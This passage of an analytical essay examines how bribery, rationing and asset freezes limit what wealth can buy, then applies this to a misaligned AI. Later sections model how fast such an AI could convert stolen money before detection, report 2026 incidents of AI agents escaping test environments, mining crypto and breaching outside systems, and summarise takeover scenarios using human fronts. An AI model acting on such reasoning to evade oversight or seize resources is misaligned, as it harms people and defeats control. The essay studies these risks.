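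McMillan and Zoido suggest that the owners could not ignore a tape that so many people had already seen or heard about. Montesinos paid the bribes in monthly instalments, which may also have mattered, because an owner had a reason to stay loyal while he expected more of them. Once the government looked likely to fall, the future instalments were worth little, and all the owners lost that reason at the same time.

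The tape might not have brought Fujimori down if the economy had been stronger or the election cleaner. Peru's growth had been weak since 1998, and his supporters had rigged the vote so blatantly that people were already protesting. In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma survived the release of similarly damaging recordings the same year.

### What the KGB paid Aldrich Ames

Montesinos bought people in institutions that he already partly controlled. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had no such control over the CIA but still bought one of its officers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how Ames, who was going through a divorce and worried about his debts, left an envelope at the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985. He asked for $50,000 and received it in cash a month later.

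By May 1989 the KGB had paid the CIA officer Aldrich Ames about $1.8 million, usually in sums of $20,000 to $50,000 per meeting. That was about $450,000 a year for a man with a salary of less than $70,000. In return, he betrayed virtually every Soviet agent of the CIA he knew about, and the Soviet authorities executed several of them.

Most spies are probably paid less than Ames was. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes an FBI agent, Leslie Wiser, who found Ames's reported total of $2.5 million surprisingly high because the Russians were "notoriously thrifty" with their agents. But we can't infer much from Ames's case about how many of his colleagues would have refused the same money. Ames also approached the KGB himself, so it didn't have to risk making an offer to someone who might report it.

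The KGB bought things that one man could deliver alone. Ames could carry secret documents out of headquarters in plastic bags, but he could not make the CIA change its policy. Similarly, a bank clerk might warn a holder that a freeze is coming but have no power to lift it. The holder may have to win over a committee to get it lifted.

### How to buy a committee for almost nothing

A committee is not necessarily more expensive to bribe than a single official. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider may be able to control a committee at no cost if he can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

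In an example from Dal Bó's 2004 draft, three neighbours own a green space together. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and fill it with houses, and she needs two of their three votes. Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour 100. She promises each of them 1 for voting yes, or 101 if the other two split and that vote is decisive. The table shows how one neighbour would fare.

| How the other two vote | He votes no | He votes yes |
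|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −100 + 101 = 1 |
| Both yes | −100 | −100 + 1 = −99 |

He is better off by 1 if he votes yes, whatever the others do. The other two reason the same way, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, because the sale would have gone through without it. The developer pays 3 in total and never pays anyone 101, while the neighbours suffer a combined net loss of 297. A sole owner who stood to lose 100 would have demanded at least 100.

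The scheme works for a committee of any size unless the decision must be unanimous. It would succeed even if the developer gained only 10 from the sale, far less than the neighbours lose.

### Why the scheme may fail

First, the neighbours have to believe the developer's promise. Suppose each of them thinks she will pay with probability r. If the other two split, a yes vote costs him 100 and brings him 101 × r on average, so he will vote yes only if r is above 99%. She could instead promise 1,000 for a decisive vote, since she doesn't expect to pay it, and r would then need to be only a little above 10%. But an excluded holder may struggle to convince anyone that he has 1,000 to pay, and nobody can sue him for it. Dal Bó suggests that a big corporation might keep its promises because it expects to deal with many legislatures, but a fugitive seldom has such a reputation to protect.

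The developer also has to see how each neighbour voted. If the ballot is secret, she can base payments only on the result, so she has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full, at a total cost of just over 200.

Finally, the neighbours must have no way to bind one another. Merely agreeing to vote no doesn't help, because each still gains by breaking the agreement. They could defeat the offer with an enforceable contract that made anyone who voted yes pay those who voted no. A rule that let any one of them require a unanimous vote would also help, because every yes vote would then be decisive and the developer would have to pay just over 300. But such a rule would give everyone a veto, which might stop a committee whose members disagree about most things from deciding anything.

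Voters may also suffer for how they vote, whatever the result. If shame or lost friendships make a yes vote as bad for each neighbour as losing 30, the developer has to pay each of them at least 30, or about 90 in all. This may help explain why Montesinos paid legislators much more than a token sum. He had twelve defectors and needed only ten, so no single defector was decisive, but each risked his reputation and possibly prison.

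*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) finds that a briber does best to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority of a committee. Each member accepts because he expects the proposal to pass anyway. The paper also finds that larger committees are cheaper to capture. But an excluded holder can hardly make a public offer to the officials freezing his assets.

### Officials who talk

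Anyone the holder approaches may report him. Suppose he needs 17 officials, the number of opposition members Montesinos bought, and each person he approaches has an independent 5% chance of reporting him to the police. If all 17 agree to his offer, the chance that nobody reports him is about 42%. If only one in four agrees, he has to approach 68 people, and the chance falls to 3%. Montesinos could take such risks because he ran the secret police and tapped the telephones of both his allies and his enemies.

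An official who takes a bribe can still betray the holder later. If the holder pays him $20,000 to let a transfer through, an enemy may offer him $30,000 to reveal where the money went. The holder can threaten to expose the official, and Montesinos filmed his meetings partly to make this threat possible. But the official can gain more by cooperating with prosecutors, and some of Montesinos's subordinates testified against him in exchange for shorter sentences.

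A bribed official also loses his value to the briber if his institution dismisses or transfers him, because the power he sells, unlike a mafioso's power to punish people, belongs to the institution and not to him.

Duplicate checks raise the price of bribery if any one of them can stop the holder. If a payment has to pass through six intermediaries, and each employs two officials who can block it independently, the holder has to bribe all twelve. If each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet for a year, the chance that they all do is only 28%. Each official is also in the position of a television owner and can demand a large share of what the payment is worth. Adding members to a committee that decides by majority does not have this effect, because the holder can ignore some of them.

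### A bribe has to be worth something to the recipient

A bribe attracts an official only if he can spend it. Montesinos usually paid in dollars, and one video shows him apologising for having only soles, the local currency. Ames made his KGB money usable by splitting cash into deposits of less than $10,000 to avoid bank reports, putting at least $950,000 into Swiss accounts and letting colleagues believe that his wife's family was rich. He paid cash for a $540,000 house. If sellers and bankers had been able to recognise KGB money and had refused it, the KGB would have had little to offer him.

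A holder who bribes an official to get past banks and sellers still depends on banks and sellers to accept the money from that official. While refusal is partial, they readily do, because the official has a good reputation and the holder's banknotes are ordinary money once he has them. If the official wants at least 50 in usable money to make up for the risk, a bribe of 50 is enough. But if sellers become suspicious and he can use only a tenth of what he receives, he will want 500. If he can use only a hundredth, he will want 5,000.

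A bribed official could pay a shopkeeper extra to accept the suspect money, but the shopkeeper would then have to spend it too. Suppose the money passes through three people, and each gives goods worth only half of what he can get for it himself. If the third can spend a bribe of 100 at full value, he gives goods worth 50 for it. The second gives 25, and the first, who deals with the official, gives 12.50. The official still gets something because the last person can spend the money at full value. If nobody can, the third person gives nothing for it, so the other two give nothing either, and the bribe is worthless.

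Bribery therefore can't rescue a holder when everyone refuses his money, because it works only if somebody is still willing to take it. But such a refusal is hard to achieve because it depends on many clerks, inspectors and shopkeepers, and as long as some people accept the holder's money, he can use it to recruit others.

A bribe can also be something the recipient uses directly. Montesinos gave away cars and promised jobs for a judge's wife and son, though he could arrange the jobs only because of his position. A fugitive might offer food or medicine, if he already had them. Gold would be less useful to an official who couldn't find a buyer.

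By 1989 the KGB had set aside another $900,000 for Ames in Moscow, and the Russians had also promised him land. Even after he had earned these, he could use them only if the Russian authorities kept their word and he could reach Russia. The FBI arrested him outside his house in February 1994. He signed over the proceeds of his spying to the US government and went to prison for life.

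## When does money stop buying at all?

A fugitive may be able to buy from a frightened seller by paying more, or get help from a frightened official by paying a bribe. Rationing is harder to get around, because the seller needs something besides money, such as a ration coupon, from every customer, not just from fugitives.

### Two currencies for one purchase

To buy rationed goods, a buyer needs both money and a coupon, permit or allotment that entitles him to them. A firm with enough money for 100 tonnes of steel but an allotment of 5 can buy only 5 tonnes. If it has M in money, the price is P per tonne and its allotment is A tonnes, the most it can buy is the smaller of M / P and A. When A is smaller, having more money doesn't let the firm buy more steel.

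The firm would like to buy somebody else's allotment. Suppose the official price is 100, and steel users would pay 160 for one more tonne. A permit to buy a tonne is then worth 60, and a firm that can buy permits pays 160 in all, a 60% premium that a rich firm can afford. Money stops buying steel only if nobody will sell a permit, so governments usually ban permit sales.

People who buy on a holder's behalf are subject to the same ration, so a holder who wants fifty times the ordinary ration of butter has to find fifty people willing to give up all of theirs, or a hundred willing to give up half.

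### Priority ratings and why they failed

The United States began its mobilisation for the Second World War by ranking orders instead of limiting quantities. Government agencies rated each contract A, B or C, with ten numbered bands under each letter (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996, *The Paradox of Planning*). Manufacturers had to finish an A-1 order before an A-2 order, so they filled orders for tanks before orders for toasters.

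An official who gave a contract the top rating could not be blamed if it ran late, so he had an incentive to rate every contract A-1. Prime contractors did the same for their subcontractors. The rating soon became a mere "hunting license," which let its holder look for materials but did not guarantee them. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ones.

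Ranking broke down because issuers gave up nothing by issuing a rating. If the mills can make 100 tonnes and the A-1 orders add up to 150, the mills can't tell from the rating which 50 tonnes to leave out. They have to choose, and a buyer with money or friends may influence their choice.

The next scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, went to the other extreme. Manufacturers had to report their contracts and stocks to the War Production Board, which would decide how much each could buy of a long list of materials. The Board had too few staff and too little time to do this well. In January 1943 a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute complained that nobody had yet devised a way to work out how much material the country needed.

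### The Controlled Materials Plan

In November 1942 the Board announced a simpler scheme, the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered only steel, copper and aluminium and allotted them by quantity. Claimant agencies, such as the Navy and the War Department, told the Board how much they needed. The Board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment, which the agency divided among its main contractors. There were seven claimant agencies at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

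Each contractor received an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket for a particular programme and month. The contractor included the number in orders to subcontractors, who passed it on with their own orders until it reached a mill. The mill supplied the metal and reported the shipment to the Board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, about 27% more than the estimated supply. The Board allotted them roughly 85% of what they asked for. It could not have made such a cut with priority ratings, because a rating has no quantity attached.

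Many historians have credited the plan with rescuing American war production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it came too late for that, because munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. They also found that agencies passed on only about 93% of the carbon steel they had received in the third quarter of 1943, which suggests that the tickets were not very valuable and that metal was no longer especially scarce.

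This makes the plan a weak test of whether a state can frustrate rich buyers, since few buyers with war contracts faced shortages. But a firm without an allotment could not legally order steel, even from a mill that had some to spare. A mill with unused capacity did have more reason to break the rules.

### A rich firm without an allotment

Such a firm could still hire workers and buy land. It might also have been able to buy a finished machine when it could not buy the steel to build one, provided that customers with better ratings had not taken them all. Manufacturers of "Class B" products, which they sold to many kinds of customer on the open market, applied to the War Production Board for their own metal. The Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) lists these products.

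It could also have bought a company with a war contract, but that company's tickets were for war work, so the new owner would have had to divert metal secretly. A contractor could probably have diverted a few tonnes unnoticed, since even a government office managed to mislead the Board. The office that allotted aluminium shapes to aircraft makers at first kept what one history calls a "double set of books", overstating its needs to get a larger share. It took two quarters to bring its stated needs into line with production.

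Money mattered more when the government revived the plan during the Korean War. Time reported that the government controlled metal for defence production and left civilian producers to compete for the rest. A rich civilian firm would have had an advantage, at least where price controls allowed it to bid.

### Rationing in the shops

The online edition of *World War II* (2009), a chapter by the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, estimates that household rationing in the United States covered slightly more than 20% of the consumer price index at its peak, measured at prewar prices. A rich family short of meat coupons could still spend freely on theatre tickets or domestic help. But some goods outside the ration were also out of reach. American factories stopped making cars for civilians in February 1942, and after that a civilian could not order a new one from them at any price.

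Sellers found many ways around the controls. The Information Economy Project quotes the historian Meg Jacobs on shops that charged "exorbitant under-the-counter prices" and candy makers who made their bars lighter. If a bar shrinks from 50 grams to 40 at the same price, everyone pays 25% more per gram. But when shops sell under the counter, rich buyers can get goods that others can't afford, which rationing is supposed to prevent.

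Rockoff, quoted by the Independent Institute, warns that any estimate of the size of these black markets has a wide margin of error because illegal sales leave poor records. If a quarter of all rationed goods had gone to illegal buyers, the black market would have handled about 5% of ordinary consumer spending at prewar prices. That would be a small share of the country's spending but more than enough to supply one rich household.

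In *Drastic Measures*, Rockoff (1984) treats black markets as a side effect of price controls but still concludes that temporary controls can do more good than harm. He also thinks a modern state can hold down prices in wartime only through "a drastic regimentation of economic life", with rationing as an important part.

In wartime Britain, wealthy people could at first add to their rations by eating in restaurants, which did not take coupons. In 1942 the government limited the price of a restaurant meal to five shillings, though expensive hotels could add a cover charge. Poorer families sometimes illegally sold clothing coupons they could not afford to use, which let richer buyers get more clothes.

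### Bread in besieged Leningrad

Money came closest to failing completely in Leningrad, which German and Finnish forces cut off in September 1941. From 20 November to 25 December, the daily bread ration was 250 grams for manual workers and 125 grams for office workers, dependants and children. Good bread would have provided about 300 calories in 125 grams, but the ration provided less because bakers added cellulose and other fillers to the flour. Estimates of civilian deaths during the siege range from about 600,000 to over a million.

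The official price of bread was low, so the ration card mattered far more than the money. Replacing a lost card became extremely difficult, and someone who lost his early in the month could starve even if he had plenty of roubles.

There was an illegal market, and survivors describe people offering gold watches, fur coats and even pianos for a loaf or less. In peacetime a high price might have brought more bread into the city, but now it could only move bread from one person to another, and a person living on 125 grams had none to spare. The sellers were mostly people with access to extra food, such as dishonest bakery and canteen workers. They could accept a watch because they expected to survive and enjoy it later.

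So the strong reading of the argument was nearly true for bread in Leningrad. Wealth still bought a very small amount of food, which may have kept some people alive until the ration rose.

### Cigarettes in a prison camp

Rations don't always have this effect. The economist R. A. Radford was a prisoner of war in Italy and Germany, and his paper *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (1945) describes camps where everyone received roughly equal rations and Red Cross parcels. Prisoners immediately began to trade because their tastes differed. A non-smoker would give a friend his cigarettes for chocolate, and within weeks prisoners were quoting every price in cigarettes. A shirt cost about 80 cigarettes, a good pastel portrait 30, and having a garment washed 2.

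Berg (2013), in *Was “Cigarette-Money” in World War II POW Camps a Case of Commodity*, disputes the popular use of this story as proof that money began as a commodity. But the camp still shows that people given equal rations buy things if they may trade what they receive. In normal times the prisoners had enough to eat, so each could spare something, while hardly anyone in Leningrad could.

The prisoners also tried issuing paper money, the Bully Mark, which the camp shop and restaurant backed fully with food. A Bully Mark was worth one cigarette at first. When deliveries of parcels and cigarettes halved in August 1944, the restaurant struggled to get popular foods, and the note fell to four fifths of a cigarette and then further. The issuers never defaulted, but they repaid the last holders in cups of coffee or prunes rather than the foods they wanted.

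A shortage of goods reduces what money can buy only if money is less scarce than the goods. In the prison camp, where cigarettes served as money, supplies of cigarettes ran out in January 1945 and supplies of food parcels in February. Food was scarce, but Radford reports that prisoners almost gave it away for cigarettes because smokers still wanted to smoke. Anyone with a hoard of cigarettes could therefore buy more food with each one than before.

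### When would a government choose to ration?

In his 1970 essay *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, the economist James Tobin argued that equal rations make most sense for essential goods whose supply cannot grow quickly. If supply can grow, a high price encourages people to produce more, and the state can help the poor by giving them money.

Martin Weitzman asked in a 1977 paper whether prices or rations are better at getting a scarce good to those who need it most. An equal ration ignores differences in need, while a price lets the rich buy more than their need would justify. Weitzman compared the two by the average squared difference between what each person receives and what their need would justify.

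Suppose half the population needs 12 kilograms of a food and the other half needs 8. A ration of 10 kilograms each misses everyone's need by 2, so the squared error is 4. If the food is sold at a price instead, and wealth makes people buy 5 kilograms more or less than they need, the squared error is 25 and rationing is better. If wealth shifts purchases by only 1 kilogram, the squared error is 1 and the price is better.

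The two economists' analyses suggest which goods a state could ration without great harm to everyone else, though neither economist was considering how to shut out an enemy. People need fairly similar amounts of bread, but firms' needs for steel or computing power differ so much that an equal ration would waste much of the supply, and officials would have to judge each firm's case instead.

### The Defense Production Act

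The United States still has some of its wartime powers under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Levin (2025) testified to Congress that many of the Act's provisions follow laws from the Second World War. The Act's powers to requisition property and fix prices and wages lapsed in 1953.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require firms to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Officials do this by placing a priority rating and a delivery date on a contract or purchase order, the agency explains elsewhere. One unexpected use, mentioned in the agency's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, was for deliveries of baby formula.

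A rating moves a favoured buyer to the front of the queue. The supplier can still sell to others, so an excluded holder can buy if anything is left. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, which is closer to the Controlled Materials Plan, but presidents have rarely used this power in recent decades.

In 2026 the government used the act largely to spend money and organise industry. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes wartime powers to fund new energy projects* (2026) reports that President Trump signed five determinations on 20 April allowing federal funding for coal, gas, oil and grid equipment. Boudreau (2026), in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, reports that in October the Energy Department was drawing on the act's funds for the power grid. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes another order that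 let munitions makers form voluntary agreements. None of these measures rationed chips or computing power. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

Two other measures came closer to denying customers things they could pay for. An October order let an electricity distributor direct very large customers to use back-up power if necessary, according to Combs's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026). A data centre could lose its grid supply even if it had paid every bill. An August order allowed the Energy Department to prohibit or license purchases of certain foreign grid equipment, according to the National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026).

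Congress has to renew most of the Defense Production Act periodically. A stopgap law extended the act's expiring powers in September 2026, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The House had voted to renew the act through 2031 as part of a defence bill, but in mid-November The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain.

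### What makes a ration hold

Steel was easier to ration than chocolate. It came from large mills that had to report their shipments, so inspectors could compare a mill's reports with its tickets, whereas they could not weigh every chocolate bar. A mill also had a valuable business to lose if it was caught cheating.

Rationing is also easier to enforce if officials can follow goods after the sale. British households had to register with a particular shop for several rationed foods, and the shop received stock only for its registered customers. A grocer who sold butter to a stranger therefore had less for his regulars, who might complain. In 1948 Britain dyed commercial petrol red so inspectors could detect it in the tank of a private car.

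Such checks work much better when the public supports them. In Radford's camp, Red Cross toilet articles were scarce and went only to prisoners who needed them. Almost everyone agreed with the rule against trading them, and it held. The camp's authorities also tried to keep food prices within 5% of an official scale by crossing out advertisements outside that range. Prisoners liked the idea of a fair price, but once the scale no longer matched what food was worth to them, they traded illegally and the authorities gave up. People might put up with rationing in a war that threatens them all, but they would probably be less patient with queues meant to stop one hidden buyer.

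Advanced computing meets some of these conditions. Only a few firms make the best chips, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. But a government that knew where every chip was might still not know whose programs each one was running. If a firm with a legal allotment could quietly rent out its spare computing time, an excluded holder without an allotment could again get computing by paying a premium.

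## Does it matter when the institutions turn hostile?

The argument that wealth fails against hostile institutions applies only once they refuse to honor it, so a holder who sees trouble coming can escape much of the harm by spending first. A bank that freezes an account can't recover money the owner has already spent, and a ration on computing power doesn't affect chips a firm bought a year earlier. Russia cut its dollar reserves over the four years before Western governments froze its money. An emigrant from Nazi Germany kept about 60% of his savings if he transferred them in 1934, but only 3% if he waited until late 1939.

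A misaligned AI might have even more to gain from acting early, because it could earn or steal money before anyone knew of a reason to refuse it.

### A race between conversion and refusal

Suppose a holder converts what he has left at a rate of x a month, and hostility arrives at a rate of h a month. Each unit of his wealth is then in a race. He gets it out at rate x and the institutions trap it at rate h, so the chance that he gets it out in time is

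x / (x + h)

This is also the share of his fortune that he can expect to convert. If x is 20% and h is 5%, hostility takes 20 months to arrive on average, and he can expect to convert 80%. If h is 50%, hostility arrives after two months on average, and he can expect to convert only 29%.

His actual result could be far from these averages. Even when h is 5%, there is about a 16% chance that the institutions turn hostile before he has converted half of his wealth. When h is 50%, that chance is about 82%.

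The part he fails to convert still has some value. In the first example of the rule for surviving purchasing power, a holder with 100 kept about 21 after a freeze and bad prices. If this holder's unconverted money loses value in the same proportion, he ends up with about 84 in the first case and 44 in the second.

Conversion also costs money, since machines wear out and money spent on parts earns no interest. Suppose converting everything today costs him 10% of his wealth, and without converting he would keep 21% if institutions turned hostile. He gains by converting only if he thinks the chance of hostility is above about 13%. Most people never expect a dispute with their bank, so they sensibly leave their money there.

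### Why spending faster can backfire

A holder who buys quickly also gets noticed sooner, so h rises with x. If h rises only in proportion to x, he still does better by buying quickly. But a large purchase may attract far more suspicion than several small ones, as Lord Mansfield thought a £1,000 note might. The table therefore assumes that h is 5% a month plus 1.25 × x², with x written as a fraction.

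| Rate of conversion per month | Rate at which hostility arrives | Expected share converted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 48% |
| 10% | 6.25% | 62% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 40% | 25% | 62% |
| 80% | 85% | 48% |

At 20% a month, the best speed in this example, he converts two thirds of his wealth. At either 5% or 80%, he converts the same smaller share, just under half. The numbers are invented, but any holder whose risk grows faster than his spending has a best speed.

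The detection lag, the time between an act and its discovery, gives him a head start. Suppose an AI steals money and nobody finds out for L months, and then the authorities freeze everything at once. It will have converted

1 − e^(−xL)

of the money. At 20% a month, a lag of ten days lets it convert about 6%, and a lag of three months lets it convert 45%. If it can convert 20% a day, ten days is enough for 86%.

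Some assets change hands much faster than that. After the Binance theft in October 2026, the thieves put about $2.4 billion out of issuers' reach while companies froze about $2.7 billion, so the two sides moved at nearly the same speed. But the thieves still had to find people who would accept their bitcoin and ether.

### How long discovery took in 2026

Companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 that give some idea of real detection lags for AI systems. The incidents are poor evidence about wealth, since none of these systems is known to have built up any.

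The shortest lag may have been at a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that an agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without being asked while the team was training it. It also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes software meant to keep the agent in a secure, isolated environment. The behaviour set off internal security alarms during training, and the researchers tightened the restrictions.

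In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Finding out who was responsible took much longer. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agent had carried it out. OpenAI publicly named its models five days later, about ten days after the attack began.

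Hugging Face could shut out an intruder without knowing who it was, but a bank has to know which customer to refuse. The relevant lag for a freeze is therefore closer to ten days than to two.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were not. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, so the longest any went undetected was about three to four months. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

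In one of these incidents, a model put a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, during which 15 real systems ran it. Nobody connected the package to Anthropic until much later, when the company reviewed its records. The same model had tried to get money for a phone number that it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found an email provider that required neither a phone number nor payment. An agent without funds could still find a free substitute, at least for something so cheap.

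These lags could be too long or too short as a guide to other cases. Anthropic ran its models without the monitoring it uses on its public products, and that monitoring might have caught them sooner. But the models generally believed they were in a simulation, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. An AI that was trying to hide would presumably take longer to find.

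Undetected cases are also missing, and they are likely to be the ones that take longest to find. Suppose ten incidents start every month, and investigators find half within a month and the other half after two years. Six months later, every known case was found within a month, although the true average is over a year. Anthropic might not have found its own cases in July if OpenAI hadn't disclosed a different one.

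### What converted wealth still needs

Even a holder who converts his money into physical assets in time usually still depends on other people. Suppose he spends his bank balance on a data centre. No bank can freeze it, but it needs electricity, spare parts and technicians, and his title to the land is an entry in a state register. If the utility cuts him off and his generators burn 6,000 litres of diesel a day, a full 60,000-litre tank lasts ten days, after which he needs a fuel dealer willing to supply him.

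A parts boycott would work more slowly. If 2% of his machines fail each month and he can't repair or replace them, he will still have half of them after almost three years. A data centre is therefore fairly safe from a hostile bank and can survive hostile suppliers for some time. It is hardly safe from a hostile state, which can send the police to a building that can't move and uses too much power to hide.

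A skill is safer because nobody can confiscate it, though a state can imprison the person who has it. A copied file may be safer still. If a holder hides 20 copies and the authorities have an independent 90% chance of finding each, the chance that at least one survives is about 88%. If the chance of finding each is 50%, at least one almost certainly survives. But a file does nothing until somebody runs it on a computer, and the computer needs power and an owner who leaves it switched on.

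For an AI, the safest assets are also among the quickest to acquire. In three months it might be able to copy its files to many computers, but it could hardly build a large data centre without a lot of help. It would have to rent computing power or persuade people to provide it, and either arrangement could end when the AI was discovered.

### An AI headquarters in human hands

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how a group of AIs might get past this stage in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes the AIs want to overthrow humanity and asks only whether they could. They would recruit human allies with promises, threats or deception, show them ways to make money, and have them rent servers and buy land. The AIs' headquarters "would officially be human property", so the authorities might struggle to detect it or respond. The AIs could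 also use a company's own servers while appearing to work for it as usual.

In the terms used here, the allies are fronts and the headquarters is converted wealth. Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers were. He expects the AIs to earn money there, buy more computing power and build factories. People would be able to see them gathering resources and acting unethically at times, but might not realise how serious the threat was. Eventually the headquarters might have enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. By then, it would be too late to refuse the AIs' money.

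He thinks they could earn so much because there could be so many of them. On his assumptions, the computing power that trained the first AI with human-level skills could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Each copy might do the work of a highly paid scientist, engineer or financial trader.

The early part of this plan looks easier than the later part. Karnofsky notes that customers can usually rent servers without appearing in person, and that a secretive trading firm wouldn't seem unusual. Factories and weapons need builders, suppliers and years of work, which make discovery more likely. The fronts, like a fugitive's, would also become less reliable as the danger grew. Karnofsky calls his scenarios speculative and says his concern does not depend on any one of them.

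An AI might also gain power without spending anything. It could break into computers instead of renting them, deceive people instead of paying them, or take control of automated factories and weapons that belong to others. Sellers couldn't prevent this by refusing its money. Some of these routes have other obstacles, though. For example, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars and would be hard to build in secret.

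Critics of such scenarios reply that a rogue AI would face opposition from other AIs as well as from humans. Other AIs and the companies using them would have property to protect, and governments with their own AIs would have good reason to stop a thief. These rivals might notice suspicious purchases that people would miss, which would raise h, and they might refuse to trade with an AI that had broken the rules.

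Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between AIs won't help people if the AIs work together toward goals that people don't share. So it matters a lot how alike the AIs are. Thousands of copies of one model may guard each other poorly, since whatever makes one willing to cheat may make the rest willing to cover for it. Models from competing companies might do better, but only if they had no way to agree on how to divide the gains.

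### Institutions that never refuse

The model assumes that institutions turn hostile sooner or later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which they may never do so, because they come to depend on AI. States and companies now need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, which gives them a reason to look after people's interests. For over a century, about 60% of national output in the United States has gone to pay for labour. If AI does most of the work, that money will stop going to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

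Suppose AI companies pay 5% of a state's taxes. The government can freeze their assets for a year and get by. If they pay 60%, and their systems also run the tax office, the government may be unable to pay the police officers who enforce the freeze. In the model, h falls as the state's dependence grows. When h reaches zero, an AI has no need to convert its wealth, because everyone keeps honouring its claims.

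Each company would hand over decisions to AI systems because its competitors were doing the same, so the change would not require a plot or a sudden leap in the systems' abilities. AI systems have no legal personality, but Kulveit and colleagues think some may come to "effectively own themselves".

However, depending on AI is different from depending on one particular AI. Modern states can't do without banks, but they can close a single bank and move its customers elsewhere. Similarly, a government with several AI suppliers could probably replace one that misbehaved. This would be much harder if every supplier used the same model, or if nobody could tell which systems were misbehaving.

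Kulveit and colleagues also show how human wealth could lose its buying power without anyone refusing to accept it. AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a pensioner's income doubles while the prices of food and heating rise tenfold. Every shop still takes her money, but her income buys only a fifth as much food and heating as before.

### When AIs hold the power and people hold the claims

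People's wealth also consists of claims, so the same argument can apply to them. If AIs became more powerful than human institutions, they might decide whether to honour people's shares, deposits and deeds.

Some forecasts assume that the rich would keep their wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that once AIs do all the work, nobody can get rich by working or starting a business. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so everyone's capital would grow at the same rate, and those who were already rich would stay rich.

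*On Owning Galaxies*, an essay attacking this kind of forecast, calls property rights "entries in government databases" that people already routinely ignore. Somebody always has to uphold them by force. The Spanish took gold from the Aztecs, who were rich but militarily weaker. *Dos Capital* adds that it is odd to call for heavy taxes on wealth while assuming that AIs will respect private property without limit.

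Several AIs might still want property rules for themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to a book by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such rules could easily leave people out. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief among other farmers. Likewise, one AI could take human property without making other AIs fear for theirs. The AIs might even be able to judge each other by inspecting each other's minds, instead of by how they treated people.

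The supplement also describes a hypothetical city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require human residents to obey them. Nobody could say exactly when or how the arrangement would end, but few people would expect it to last.

Guive Assadi, who argues for AI property rights, thinks AIs would have a selfish reason to respect human property. He told the AXRP podcast that the property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and that the other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it. They don't, he argues, partly because everyone else would then wonder who was next. He expects AIs to come in generations of increasing ability. If an older AI helped take people's property because they were useless, it would set a precedent that could be used against it when it became obsolete too, and it might still have savings to lose.

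Daniel Filan, the interviewer, doubted that AIs would see themselves in people the way other Americans see themselves in Alaskans. He suggested they might distinguish between owners who still produce something and owners who don't. Assadi replied that this wouldn't reassure an AI that expected to stop producing one day. He asked why, if upgrades could keep AIs productive, people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought it would be much easier to inspect and improve an AI than a human brain.

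Assadi's argument is strongest if there are many AIs with separate goals, each unsure of its future position. It is weak if one AI, or one close alliance, becomes strong enough to have nobody to fear. The supplement describes that outcome as quite plausible but not certain.

People would be safer if AIs still needed them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that both sides could gain more from trade than from conflict. In Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's version of this future, as Assadi describes it, AIs hire people for jobs such as maintaining data centres. As long as an AI needs people to repair its machines, it has a reason to keep paying them in money they can use, but it loses that reason once robots can do the repairs.

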